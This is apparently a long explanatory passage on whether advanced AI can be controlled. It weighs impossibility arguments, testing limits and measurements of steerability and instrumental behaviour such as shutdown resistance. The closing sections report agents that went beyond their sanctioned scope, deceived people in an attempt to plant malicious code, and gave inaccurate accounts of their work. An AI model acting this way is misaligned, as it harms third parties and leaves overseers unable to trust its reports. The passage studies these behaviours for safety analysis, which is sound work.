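*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, accepts the mathematics but not the conclusion. It argues that engineers need to check only the program they are about to run, not every possible program, and that they can write it so that it is easy to check. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no general procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. As for the assumption about running any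 program, a person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any computation too, but people don't pick computations at random, and engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary ones.

Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment also requires more than safety, because their gatekeeper has to block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. Keeping a system within a set requires only blocking the harmful runs. A gatekeeper that allows a program only when given a valid proof of its safety never lets a harmful one through, provided the proof's assumptions are true. It would refuse the program about even numbers, which may well be harmless, but little would be lost. Such a gatekeeper is conservative in Blanchini and Miani's sense, and Rice's theorem does not rule it out.

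Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the busy beaver problem, in which a particular case has since been solved although no general method exists. A *busy beaver* is a Turing machine, a very simple idealised computer, that writes as many symbols as any machine of its size can before stopping. No program can identify the busy beavers of every size. In 2021 even the five-state case was unsettled, because there were about 40 machines that nobody had proved would run for ever. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof. It confirmed that the record holder since 1989, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, is the five-state busy beaver. Solving this case took decades, even though the machines have only five states.

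In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose building AI systems from operations with proven properties and ensuring that they always stop. In the preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), they observe that an ordinary neural network already does a fixed amount of computation for each input. If the input is L bits long, someone could in principle check the output for all 2ᴸ inputs, but in practice there are far too many. A message of only 100 characters, at eight bits each, can take about 10²⁴⁰ forms, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

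Knowing that a program always stops isn't enough to check its behavior completely, though Melo and colleagues sometimes write as if it were. For example, a program could take a whole number n, run another program, T, for n steps, and output 1 if T has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. This program stops for every n, but deciding whether it ever outputs 1 means deciding whether T ever stops, which no general method can do. A complete check is possible only if the inputs are limited too.

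A less demanding scheme in the preprint checks the network's outputs instead of the network itself. A *judge*, a program that classifies each output as acceptable or not, examines every output before it takes effect and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless substitute. By construction, every output that leaves the system then satisfies the judge. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that writing the judge is the main difficulty, and the car driving towards a wall shows two reasons why. A judge that only checks whether the car has hit the wall will approve every action until the car is 20 metres away and can no longer avoid it. The judge has to use the safe set instead of the allowed set, which requires knowing where actions lead. It also needs a harmless substitute. A chatbot can always decline to answer, but a car moving at 72 km/h has no equally harmless option, because it keeps moving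 towards the wall if the system does nothing.

The guarantee can also fail when engineers put the network in a loop to make an *agent*, an AI system that repeatedly acts, observes the result and acts again. A judge that approves each action separately may miss the harm in a sequence of them, and the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the agent into one of a few final states after a fixed number of steps. They suggest about 32 such states, few enough for human experts to examine each one. The counter limits how long the agent acts, but the agent's effects can continue after it stops. An agent that stopped on time could still leave the world outside the allowed set if it had started another program or persuaded someone to build a factory.

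Undecidability therefore doesn't rule out even guaranteed control, as long as designers can choose what they build. It does rule out a universal checker that catches every harmful AI and passes all the rest, so designers can't build an AI by any method that works and then rely on such a checker. Undecidability is even less of an obstacle to weaker aims. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods could make the rate of wrong verdicts as small as one likes, though never zero. Over a limited period, undecidability is no obstacle in principle, because anyone can find out what a program does in its first million steps on a known input by running it for a million steps in isolation. In practice the input is hard to know, because for an AI at work it includes how the world responds.

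No one yet knows whether an AI can be both checkable and powerful. Engineers use formal proofs for tasks such as scheduling trains, but Alfonseca and colleagues think the restrictions needed for such proofs would make an AI useless against epidemics or poverty. CSER replies that those problems aren't arbitrary either, so solving them shouldn't require arbitrary programs. Neither group has a proof, and no one has built a system that would settle the question.

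New claims of impossibility still rely on the same theorems. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses the work of Gödel and Turing to argue that any AI expressive enough for general intelligence will behave unpredictably. Even if that is true, it leaves open whether the AI could be kept within a safe set, because unpredictable behavior can still stay within limits. For example, repeatedly applying the rule 4x(1 − x) to a number between 0 and 1 produces unpredictable values that never leave that interval.

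### Four ways to stop a car

Yampolskiy treats undecidability as one of many reasons for pessimism. He argues that if controlling an AI requires solving a problem that theorists have proved unsolvable, then control is impossible. The argument is valid, but critics of Alfonseca and colleagues reject its premise, since controlling one well-designed system doesn't require a method that works for all systems. His more distinctive argument is that people want two incompatible things from control.

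He explains it using the four kinds of control that he and Brcic listed in their survey. In his example, a passenger in a self-driving car says, "Please stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the car does |
| --- | --- |
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | Pulls over at the first safe place |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop |
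| Delegated | Waits for no order and drives to the gym, because the passenger would benefit from exercise |

The passenger has most control in the first row and least in the last. Explicit control is dangerous because people give careless, contradictory and sometimes malicious orders. Delegated control protects them from their own orders, but it puts the machine in charge. Yampolskiy thinks this would not be safe either. A machine that always agreed with people would be useless as an adviser, and one that disagreed would have to impose its values on them or replace them with people who share those values. He regards implicit and aligned control as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control, and writes that humanity "is either protected or respected, but not both." As an AI becomes more capable, he expects it to become more autonomous and people to have less control over it.

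Full control of a machine can conflict with safety. A car isn't safe if a drunk passenger can always stop it on the motorway, but preventing him from doing so takes away some of his control. A designer can limit this loss by letting people choose freely within a safe set and having the machine refuse only what lies outside it. Many airliners work roughly like this. In normal operation, the computers intervene only when the pilot's commands would stall the aircraft or tip it too far over, so the pilot gives up a little control for a lot of safety. How well this would work for an AI depends on whether anyone can define the boundary, which is easier for an aeroplane's angle than for an AI's effect on a society.

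Yampolskiy imagines giving an AI the order "Disobey!" to show that complete explicit control is impossible. Obeying the order would mean disobeying it, and disobeying it would mean obeying it, so no machine can follow it. This matters little for staying within limits, because an AI that responded by doing nothing, or by asking what the speaker meant, would remain in any sensible allowed set. Brcic and Yampolskiy's own survey lists the uncontrollability of AI as proved only "under degenerate conditions".

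Yampolskiy also draws on control theory, quoting Ashby's observation that a regulator can never be perfect if it gets information about disturbances only through the errors they cause. Holding the error at exactly zero would cut off that information. This is a sound argument for letting the error vary within a band, as every thermostat does. He also cites the *good regulator theorem*, according to which every good regulator of a system must contain a model of it. In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy note that the theorem applies to the simplest optimal regulators, and that a regulator can be good enough without being optimal.

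All of this supports a modest conclusion, and Yampolskiy's formal claim is modest. He sets out to prove that people cannot have both safety and control "with 100% certainty". He accepts that people can fully control simple systems, such as a program that plays noughts and crosses, and that a compromise between control and autonomy could produce a very beneficial AI with limited risk. His view is bleak because he also claims that safety cannot be partial when human survival is at stake. But a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is much better than an even chance. His argument therefore rules out complete control of an advanced AI, but leaves open whether control is probable and how large the risk would be.

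The opinions he collected on that question differed widely. One writer put the chance that advanced AI will share its operators' aims, in a narrow sense, at about 80 per cent. Another put the chance of solving a harder version of the problem within twenty years at about 1 per cent. Neither figure comes from a calculation that others could check.

### A rule that changes at midnight

Engineers usually estimate such risks by testing. In the Scientific American article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, Arvan (2025) argues that tests cannot show that a *large language model*, the kind of AI behind most chatbots, has learned what its makers intended.

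A model might have learned the rule "tell humans the truth", or it might have learned to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026 and then to lie in pursuit of its own goals. Every test before that moment gives the same result under both rules. The date has passed without any model gaining such power, but the same example can be written with a later date. Researchers also can't test the condition that matters most, because no one can safely give a model power over humanity to see what happens. Arvan adds that looking inside the model doesn't help, because researchers would still be generalising from a limited number of observations.

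A small case shows the logic. Suppose a system gives a yes or no answer in each of 20 possible situations, and testers find that it is right in 15 of them. Five situations remain, so 2⁵ = 32 different rules fit all the results, and only one of them is right every time. If all 32 were equally likely, the chance that the system is fully reliable would be about 3 per cent. For a language model, the number of untested situations is far larger. (Arvan calls the possible prompts "uncountably" many. A model that accepts prompts up to a fixed length has only finitely many, but too many for anyone to test.)

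The argument has a long history in philosophy. In the 1950s Nelson Goodman defined "grue" to apply to green things examined before a certain future date and to blue things not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. Nobody expects emeralds first examined after that date to be blue, but the observations so far do not, by themselves, justify choosing "green" over "grue".

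This suggests that Arvan's argument proves too much. It applies equally to the claims that bread will keep nourishing people and that a bridge that carried today's traffic will carry tomorrow's. People rely on such claims and are usually right, because the rules that fit the evidence are not all equally likely. The *no free lunch theorems* of machine learning make this point more precise. According to Brcic and Yampolskiy, they imply that all methods of learning from examples perform equally well if every possible problem is equally likely, but that some do better than others when the problems have structure. *Counting arguments and AI*, an essay about a related argument, points out that reasoning from the number of possibilities would also seem to rule out a mobile phone's autocorrect, which clearly works better than chance. Language models generalise in helpful ways too. For instance, models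 that learned to follow instructions from examples in English often follow instructions in other languages.

The objection also applies to Arvan's own remedy. He thinks people can get adequately aligned behaviour from AI only the way they get it from each other, through police, armies and social incentives that deter misbehaviour. But the evidence that an incentive works is also a finite set of observations. A citizen who has obeyed the law for thirty years may have been following a rule to obey it only until some future date.

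Part of the argument still applies to language models, because a model with goals of its own, unlike an emerald, might gain a great deal from looking honest until it has power. Arvan says that models already recognise some tests and adapt their answers. If so, the deviant rule is no longer an arbitrary invention like "grue", because there is a reason why a system might follow it. The worry then depends on whether some AI systems will have hidden goals and be able to tell tests from real use, which is partly an empirical question.

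When this worry doesn't apply, testing can put a statistical limit on a system's rate of serious errors. If the system makes no serious error in 3,000 cases drawn at random from the situations in which people will use it, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its rate of serious errors there is below one in a thousand. That still allows up to a thousand serious errors in a million uses. To lower the limit to one in a million, they would need about three million such tests without a serious error. The calculation doesn't hold for situations that are missing from the tests, or if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test.

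Arvan is therefore right that tests alone can't guarantee control. They can support a claim of probable control, but only while conditions stay like those in the tests. That excludes the case he cares about most, in which an AI gains far more power than it had during testing. His argument doesn't apply to proofs, however, because a proof about a program also covers untested inputs. The question is again whether people can build capable AI systems that are simple enough for such proofs.

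### Parts that outgrow their correction

A proof applies to a system as it was when the proof was made, and an advanced AI might change later. It might rewrite its own code, design its own hardware and run the factories that make its spare parts. *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, an essay by Remmelt Ellen based on the work of the systems theorist Forrest Landry, argues that such machinery would eventually escape any control, including control by the AI itself.

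Ellen defines general AI as learning machinery that no longer needs people to operate or maintain it. On this definition an automated economy would count, and a chatbot in a data centre that people run would not. His argument has five steps:

1. Self-sufficient machinery consists of a huge number of parts that it keeps repairing, replacing and redesigning.
2. To keep their effects safe, something has to detect them, model the surroundings, simulate what will follow, compare the result with a standard and make corrections. Each of these steps has limits, so some effects always escape.
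3. Among the effects that escape, some happen to help the parts that cause them to last or multiply. Those parts become more common, as well-adapted animals do under natural selection.
4. Machines do well in conditions that kill people. Makers of silicon chips, for example, melt silicon at over 1,400 °C, and hardware can run in places too cold, dry or toxic for a human body.
5. So the machinery gradually changes the planet until people can't live on it.

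He calls the process in the third and fourth steps *substrate-needs convergence*. Parts of an AI could spread harmful conditions without any system having a hostile goal or planning it, much as feathers evolved without dinosaurs wanting to fly. This makes the argument different from most warnings about AI, and in principle it applies even to an AI whose goals its designers got exactly right.

The second step is true of every control system, including the thermostat, which never detects most draughts. Ellen recognises this and says that the question is whether the control available exceeds the control that safety requires. That is the right question, and a defender of the bounded-set definition would ask much the same one, but the essay doesn't estimate either quantity. Ellen argues instead that failures compound across the steps of the control loop. If each of the five steps handled 90 per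 cent of harmful effects correctly, for instance, the whole loop would handle only 59 per cent. But the loop runs repeatedly, so if an effect persists and the loop has the same chance of catching it each time, only about 1 per cent of effects will escape five rounds. This doesn't hold for effects that the sensors can never detect or that do irreversible damage in the first round, and Ellen's case depends on there being enough of those.

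Readers raised several objections to Ellen's argument. One proposed "one-shot alignment", in which the first AI takes a single, carefully chosen action, probably launching a second, extremely robust AI, so that the first never enters a feedback loop with the world. Ellen replied that the burden of proof is on anyone who claims this would work. That is a reasonable demand on people who want to build such an AI, but it doesn't help establish that safe AI is impossible, because anyone who claims impossibility also has a burden of proof. The proposal is still weak, because Ellen's argument applies to the second AI if it watches the results and corrects its actions, and if it doesn't, its plans are like the launch of a pinball.

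Another critic asked why machines that need different conditions couldn't move elsewhere in the solar system. Ellen answered that a changing population of machines doesn't make decisions as a group. Some would stay because leaving takes a lot of resources, and those that stayed would have more resources on Earth to multiply with.

The critic then cited India as a case of a more intelligent species restraining itself, since most people there have refrained from eating cows for many generations although they could use the meat. A third reader weakened the example by suggesting that the custom serves a need, because it lets a family without pasture own a cow that grazes on other people's land. Ellen rejected all such comparisons because neither people nor cows are self-sufficient machinery. But the third step of his argument relies on a comparison with natural selection, so evidence about when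 selection defeats restraint is relevant to it.

In the most serious objection, the critic granted that domesticated animals may turn wild again within a few generations, but argued that an AI with superhuman abilities might preserve its values so reliably that nobody would expect a failure even on geological timescales. Some arithmetic shows why this isn't absurd. Suppose a machine stores its basic instructions in several copies, and each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming corrupted on any day. Every night the machine compares the copies and restores them all to the majority version.

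| Copies | Average time before a majority fail on the same day |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.7 years |
| 3 | About 900 years |
| 5 | About 270,000 years |
| 7 | About 78 million years |

If the copies fail independently, each added pair multiplies the expected time by about 300, so variation and copying errors don't lead to drift within any period that matters. The extra copies don't help if one faulty update reaches all seven at once. The scheme also protects only the instructions. Ellen is concerned about what the machinery does to the air, water and soil, and a machine can follow unchanged instructions while causing a buildup of effects that those instructions don't cover.

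### A region to find, enter and never leave

Will Petillo, who has also written in defence of this argument, says that keeping self-sufficient AI compatible with human life would require a safe region, a set of conditions in which the two can coexist. People would have to find that region, get the world into it, and make sure the world never leaves.

Keeping an advanced AI within a safe set is close to a problem in the mathematics of viability. It requires calculating the safe set, steering into it from the present state, and never leaving it, which is called controlled invariance. Each step can fail separately. The safe set might be empty, which is in effect what Ellen and Landry claim. It might exist but be out of reach from the world's present state, or people might reach it and then meet a disturbance larger than they had allowed for.

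Requiring that the system never leave the region is demanding. The table gives the chance that the system is still inside, assuming some chance each year that it leaves for good.

| Years | Risk of 1% every year | Risk of 0.1% every year | Risk of 1% in the first year, falling by a tenth each year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 94% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

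If the yearly risk is constant, however small, the system is certain to leave the safe set eventually. If the risk falls fast enough, the system may well stay for ever, as it does about nine times in ten in the last column. Petillo's version of the argument is therefore strong if the risk has a floor that no improvement can lower. Selection among parts that nobody fully monitors could create such a floor, but an AI that gets better at finding and correcting its own faults could keep lowering the risk. The essay explicitly omits the formal reasoning needed to settle whether such a floor exists.

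As it stands, the argument from drift gives a good reason to doubt any permanent guarantee about self-sufficient machinery, since such a guarantee would need a bound on every disturbance that the machinery's future parts could cause. It doesn't show that lasting control is improbable. It has little bearing on control over limited periods, and none on systems that still depend on people for power, chips and repairs. Even if the safe set is empty, the argument doesn't establish whether the world could stay within limits for ten years or ten million.

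The critic who raised the example of the cows thought these considerations show that self-sufficient AI is unwise, and that presenting them as a proof of impossibility weakens them. Ellen answered that practical impossibility would be reason enough to restrict AI development. He may be right, but practical impossibility depends on how large the yearly risk is and how fast it could fall. Neither he nor his critics have an estimate of either.

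## How well current AI systems stay within limits

Researchers can measure how well today's AI systems stay within the limits people set for them, unlike the yearly risk from self-sufficient machinery that doesn't exist yet. Some treat a language model as a control system and use the tools of control theory to do this.

### A conversation as a control system

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. To write, it picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. The text so far is therefore the state, and unlike the state of a room, it gets longer at every step. This state determines everything that follows if the model always picks the most likely token, but only how likely each continuation is if the model picks at random according to the probabilities.

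The input is usually a *prompt*, the text that someone gives the model. Engineers with access to the model's internals can also change its *activations*, the numbers that the units of its network pass to one another while processing a text. This second kind of input is called *activation steering*. The output is the text the model writes, or a measured attribute of that text, such as its length or formality.

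Whether a piece of text is an input or a disturbance depends on who writes it. For a shop that runs a chatbot, the input is the standing instructions it writes for the chatbot, and the disturbances are the messages customers type and any web pages the chatbot reads. The shop wants to know whether it can write instructions that keep the replies acceptable whatever customers type, while a customer with a grudge wants to know whether any message will get an unacceptable reply.

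A customer needs only one successful message to show that a shop's model can produce a given output. The shop can't prove that the model will never produce it, however many good replies it collects, because a message no one has tried might still succeed. It is therefore much easier to show that a model can produce an output than that it can't, and most measurements so far concern what models can produce.

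### Prompts that produce a chosen word

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) tried to map a language model's *reachable set*, the set of outputs that permitted prompts can produce from a given text. They took short passages from Wikipedia and searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that, placed before a passage, would make a chosen token the model's most likely next token. The prompts didn't have to make sense. They tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, all small by present standards.

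| Chosen token | How often the search succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| The token that really came next in the passage | Over 97% |
| One of the 75 tokens the model rated likeliest | Over 85% |
| A token picked at random from all ranks (Falcon-7b only) | 46% |

Some tokens that were among a model's least likely outputs became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. An output that is unlikely in ordinary use may therefore still be produced with the right prompt.

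The 46 per cent is a lower bound, because the search tried only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁸ prompts of ten tokens, so prompts do not lack variety in Ashby's sense. The other tokens may be unreachable, or they may need a prompt that nobody has found.

Bhargava and colleagues also proved a result about exclusion. It concerns *attention*, the part of the network in which tokens exchange information. The output of an attention layer combines a contribution from the fixed text with a contribution from the prompt. If the fixed text's contribution points too far away from a target, a short prompt cannot cancel the difference. In symbols, the target is unreachable with k prompt tokens if

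d > kγ,

where d is the size of the part of the fixed text's contribution that points away from the target, and γ depends on the fixed text, the layer's weights and the largest permitted size of a prompt token's representation. Because the right side grows with k, longer prompts make fewer targets provably unreachable. The theorem covers a single attention layer. A real model stacks dozens of them with other operations in between, so the theorem doesn't show that a whole model is unable to write any particular word.

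Later research has moved from prompts towards the model's internals. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on prompts, edits to a model's parameters and changes to its activations. One line of this work aims directly at staying within a set. According to *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025), a method that Cheng and Amo Alonso published in 2024 moves a model's activations into a region classed as safe before the model writes each token. The calculation treats the model as linear, so its guarantee depends on how accurate that approximation is.

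*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal state directly, almost always puts the model into a state that no prompt can produce. The proof doesn't cover models that store their numbers in heavily rounded form, but experiments on one such model gave similar results. Making a model misbehave by steering it therefore doesn't show that a user could do the same with a prompt. Tests that use only prompts also don't cover the states that steering creates, though nobody yet knows how close those states are to ones that prompts can produce.

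### What ordinary requests can achieve

Bhargava and colleagues searched for unusual prompts that would produce a single token. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, asked what ordinary requests can achieve over a conversation. In their main experiment, a user asks a model for a very short story with a formality of, say, 25.65 per cent. A separate program scores the reply. If the score doesn't match the request, the user's next message gives both numbers and asks for another try. This is a feedback loop like the thermostat's, and it runs for up to five turns.

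The method estimates what the user can achieve in four steps:

1. Divide the possible scores into bins. Formality, with a tolerance of ten percentage points, needs ten.
2. Start from one opening of a conversation, pick a request at random, run the conversation and record the bin of the final reply.
3. Repeat this until every common bin has almost certainly turned up. The bins found are the estimated reachable set for that opening.
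4. Do the same from many other openings, and keep only the bins found from all of them. These form the estimated *controllable set*.

A short calculation gives the number of repeats. If a bin turns up with probability at least p on each try, then m tries all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)^m. With N bins, the chance of missing any such bin is at most

N(1 − p)^m.

For ten bins and a p of 5 per cent, 104 tries bring this below 5 per cent. Cheng and colleagues checked the result by running the procedure 200 times on Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, and found that about 40 tries were enough in practice.

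Similar reasoning gives the number of openings. If fewer than 90 per cent of openings can reach an output, the chance that k random openings all reach it is below 0.9^k. Cheng and colleagues' settings require at least 57 openings, which puts this chance below about 1 in 400.

The guarantee doesn't depend on knowing how the model works, so it applies to any system whose outputs fall into a finite number of bins. But it covers only outputs that turn up at least 5 per cent of the time, and only for the kinds of request, openings and scoring program used in the test. If a bin never turns up, people can conclude that it is uncommon under those requests, but some other request might still reach it.

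This is a serious restriction for anyone who wants to exclude an output. As in any random testing, rarer outputs take more samples to find, and a hostile user doesn't pick requests at random. (The arithmetic needs care too. Cheng and colleagues' own example about toxic language has eight bins and a p of one in a thousand, and they say it takes 2,204 samples. Their formula gives about 5,073, so they seem to have mixed two kinds of logarithm.)

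### Why GenCtrl calls controllability fragile

Cheng and colleagues tested three language models with three to four billion parameters each, the numbers a model learns in training. They also tested larger and smaller versions of one of these models, and several text-to-image models. The table shows the share of each range that was in the estimated controllable set after five turns, when the first message included five worked examples.

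| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formality from 0 to 100% | Part | All | All |
| Average word length from 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| Text of 1 to 10 characters | Under 80% | Under 80% | 80% |
| An even or an odd number | Part | All | Part |

A model's result on one task is a poor predictor of its result on another. Qwen3-4B covered the whole range of formality but only 7 per cent of the range of word lengths. Gemma3-4B did best on word length, but the users couldn't reliably get both even and odd numbers from it. Without worked examples, none of the three models covered the whole range of formality within five turns. Cheng and colleagues use the word "fragile" for this variation between models, tasks and prompts.

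Feedback helped less than one might expect. In the conversation with a target of 25.65 per cent formality, Qwen3-4B's first attempt scored 12.27 and its second 25.24, which was close enough. When the user asked for 96.31 per cent, the model's first four attempts all scored between 99.6 and 99.8, although the user said each time that the text was too formal. The fifth attempt was identical to the second. In many other conversations the corrections overshot, even though the model had been given both the target and the error.

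Among versions of Qwen with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the controllable range of formality grew steadily with size, but accuracy improved less. Without worked examples, the largest version missed the requested formality by about 25 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for replies of random formality. The leading commercial models are far larger than these and would probably do better on such simple tasks, but the experiment doesn't measure by how much.

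A model can have high accuracy but low coverage, or the reverse. SmolLM3-3B usually gave an even or odd number as the user requested, but it still failed the controllability test. To see how this can happen, suppose a model obeys every request except after one opening in eight, when it always gives an odd number. If half the requests are for even numbers, it obeys about 94 per cent of all requests. But the user can't get an even number from more than a tenth of the openings, so even numbers don't belong to the controllable set.

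GenCtrl is stricter than its definition. Cheng and colleagues say their estimate never leaves out an output that belongs in the controllable set, but a single opening that cannot reach an output removes it. With 57 openings, an output that 99 per cent of openings can reach would drop out more than 40 per cent of the time. Some failures in the table may therefore come from a few unlucky openings. This makes the results look worse than they are for someone who wants a typical conversation to go well, but someone who needs every conversation to go well would want the test to find those openings.

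Two image models, FLUX-s and SDXL, showed the opposite pattern. They produced every level of colour saturation from 0 to 100 per cent, so they were controllable by the coverage measure, but the saturation of their pictures had almost nothing to do with the number requested (the correlation was below 0.1). The paper calls saturation "not controllable" in its main text, which fits the weak correlation, and theoretically controllable in its appendix, which fits the full coverage. FLUX-s did much better at counting. When asked for up to 20 objects, it was typically off by about three and a half.

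All these tests measure whether a user can bring the output to any chosen value, which is the textbook sense of output controllability, rather than whether the output stays within limits. When users asked Qwen3-4B for long average word lengths, it tended to fall back on stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat". A user can't steer a model that does this, but its output is harmless.

### Steering away from instrumental behaviour

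People worry more about outputs in which a model resists its operators. Many theorists expect *instrumental convergence*, meaning that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding shutdown or escaping monitoring, because these help with almost any final goal. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) measured how far a few sentences at the end of a prompt could encourage or discourage such behaviour.

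He used 76 written scenarios and six versions of Qwen3. The Base versions had only learned to continue text, the Instruct versions were further trained to follow instructions, and the Thinking versions were further trained to reason at length. In one ending, he told the model to put finishing its task without interruption first and to preserve its ability to act. In the other, he told it to be open and comply with human overrides, and forbade it to deceive or resist shutdown. Another AI model then judged whether each response proposed or endorsed instrumental behaviour, and whether it refused the task on safety grounds.

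| Model | Instrumental, encouraged | Instrumental, discouraged | Refusals, encouraged | Refusals, discouraged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4B Base | 65.9% | 23.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 4B Instruct | 71.8% | 4.2% | 11.3% | 5.6% |
| 4B Thinking | 81.7% | 9.9% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| 30B Base | 60.0% | 25.4% | 0% | 2.8% |
| 30B Instruct | 81.7% | 2.8% | 12.7% | 19.7% |
| 30B Thinking | 73.2% | 4.2% | 9.9% | 21.1% |

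The differences between the two endings are large, especially in the models trained to follow instructions. This is evidence against the idea that more capable models are always harder to steer, at least over this range of sizes. Hoscilowicz warns against drawing conclusions from differences of a few percentage points, so the apparent advantage of the 30B models over the 4B ones could be chance. He didn't test a neutral ending, so the figures don't show how much the discouraging ending improved on what the models would have done anyway.

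The lowest rate of instrumental behaviour, 2.8 per cent, probably represents two of 71 scored responses, since the published percentages fit that total. If the scenarios were a random sample of the situations a model might meet, two failures in 71 would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 9 per cent. But the scenarios aren't a random sample, and nobody looked for the wording most likely to defeat the instruction.

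Steering also had an unintended effect on refusals. Under the discouraging ending, which instructed the models to be open and compliant, the 30B Thinking model refused 21 per cent of the tasks, compared with 10 per cent under the encouraging ending. Hoscilowicz infers that some of the fall in instrumental behaviour came from refusals. In the two 4B models that had further training, refusals were rarer under the discouraging ending. The effect therefore differed in direction within the same model family, and someone who had tested only the small models would have predicted it wrongly for the 30B model. A refusal is a safe reply in many of these scenarios, but an operator who needs the work done would consider it a drawback.

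Hoscilowicz stresses another reading of the experiment. He distinguishes *authorised steerability*, the ability of builders and users to get the behaviour they intend, from *unauthorised steerability*, the ability of attackers to get behaviour the builders forbid. The sentences that raised instrumental behaviour to 82 per cent were as short and simple as those that lowered it to 3 per cent. A responsive model is easy to keep within limits when the operator writes the ending, but its responsiveness also makes it easy to push out of them when an attacker can write it. The problem is worst for models whose weights anyone can download, because an attacker can retrain the model as well as prompt it.

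### Agents on the open internet

An agent can carry out actions that a model in these scenarios only describes. In late July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran agents based on seven models 122 times to compare two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking skill. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, disclosed that in ten of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the real internet, directed at real people and organisations.

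| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent deceived people while trying to get malicious code into a public software project. A human maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm, though it said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because someone was vigilant. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered the Mythos 5 episode its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions.

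The test conditions matter a great deal because AISI had left a limit unstated and removed some of the usual means of enforcing limits. It hadn't told the agents to leave outside people and systems alone, since it assumed that models with safety training wouldn't need telling. It had also switched off the filters developers normally use to block hacking, and had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions implied that the task had no permitted solution. The agents didn't break out of the isolated machines they ran on.

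Agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task as intended, so the mistaken instructions can't explain every case. AISI couldn't establish when the agents reasoned about the targets as real and when they reasoned about them as part of a fictional exercise.

Agents stayed within limits 92 per cent of the time on average, but this figure describes none of the models. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21 per cent of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 per cent. The five models that never went out of bounds had only about nine runs each. A model that went out of bounds in a quarter of its runs would still have a one in thirteen chance of staying within limits in all nine.

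The runs weren't independent either. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and some agents found and used accounts and material that earlier agents had left online. Statistical limits on failure rates, such as the rule that 3,000 tests without a failure support a rate below one in a thousand, assume that the tests are independent. When one agent can change the conditions the next one starts in, an early failure can make later ones more likely.

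For these reasons, the AISI figures are weak evidence of how often such things happen in ordinary use. They do show that such things can happen, though one run would have been enough to show that. Before July, someone could have argued that models with safety training would not deceive strangers to finish a test, and AISI had acted on a similar assumption.

Later simulations suggest that stating the missing limit would not have been enough. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI tested it in simulated settings with OpenAI's standard safeguards off. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, and GPT-5.5 in none of a smaller set. Some of Astra's attacks came after explicit instructions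 that anything not listed as in scope was off limits. In some runs, Astra wrote in its reasoning that an action was out of scope, then gave an excuse for taking it, such as that it was harmless. AISI noted that Astra might have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation, but still counted these runs as failures to follow instructions.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in OpenAI's internal tests, the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking the user's permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

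Inaccurate reporting is a more serious fault than it may sound, because an agent's supervisor relies partly on the agent's own reports. Those reports may show the agent staying within its limits when it is not.

GPT-6.1 Astra had also improved in that it was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a difficult task is complete. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain as saying that it remains hard to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope against letting it push through obstacles. An agent needs some persistence to be useful, but it is dangerous if it treats a missing permission as an obstacle to get past. OpenAI planned to investigate the decline, so it isn't certain that the extra persistence caused it. If it did, this is a larger example of what happened with the refusals in Hoscilowicz's experiment, where a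 change aimed at one attribute affected another.

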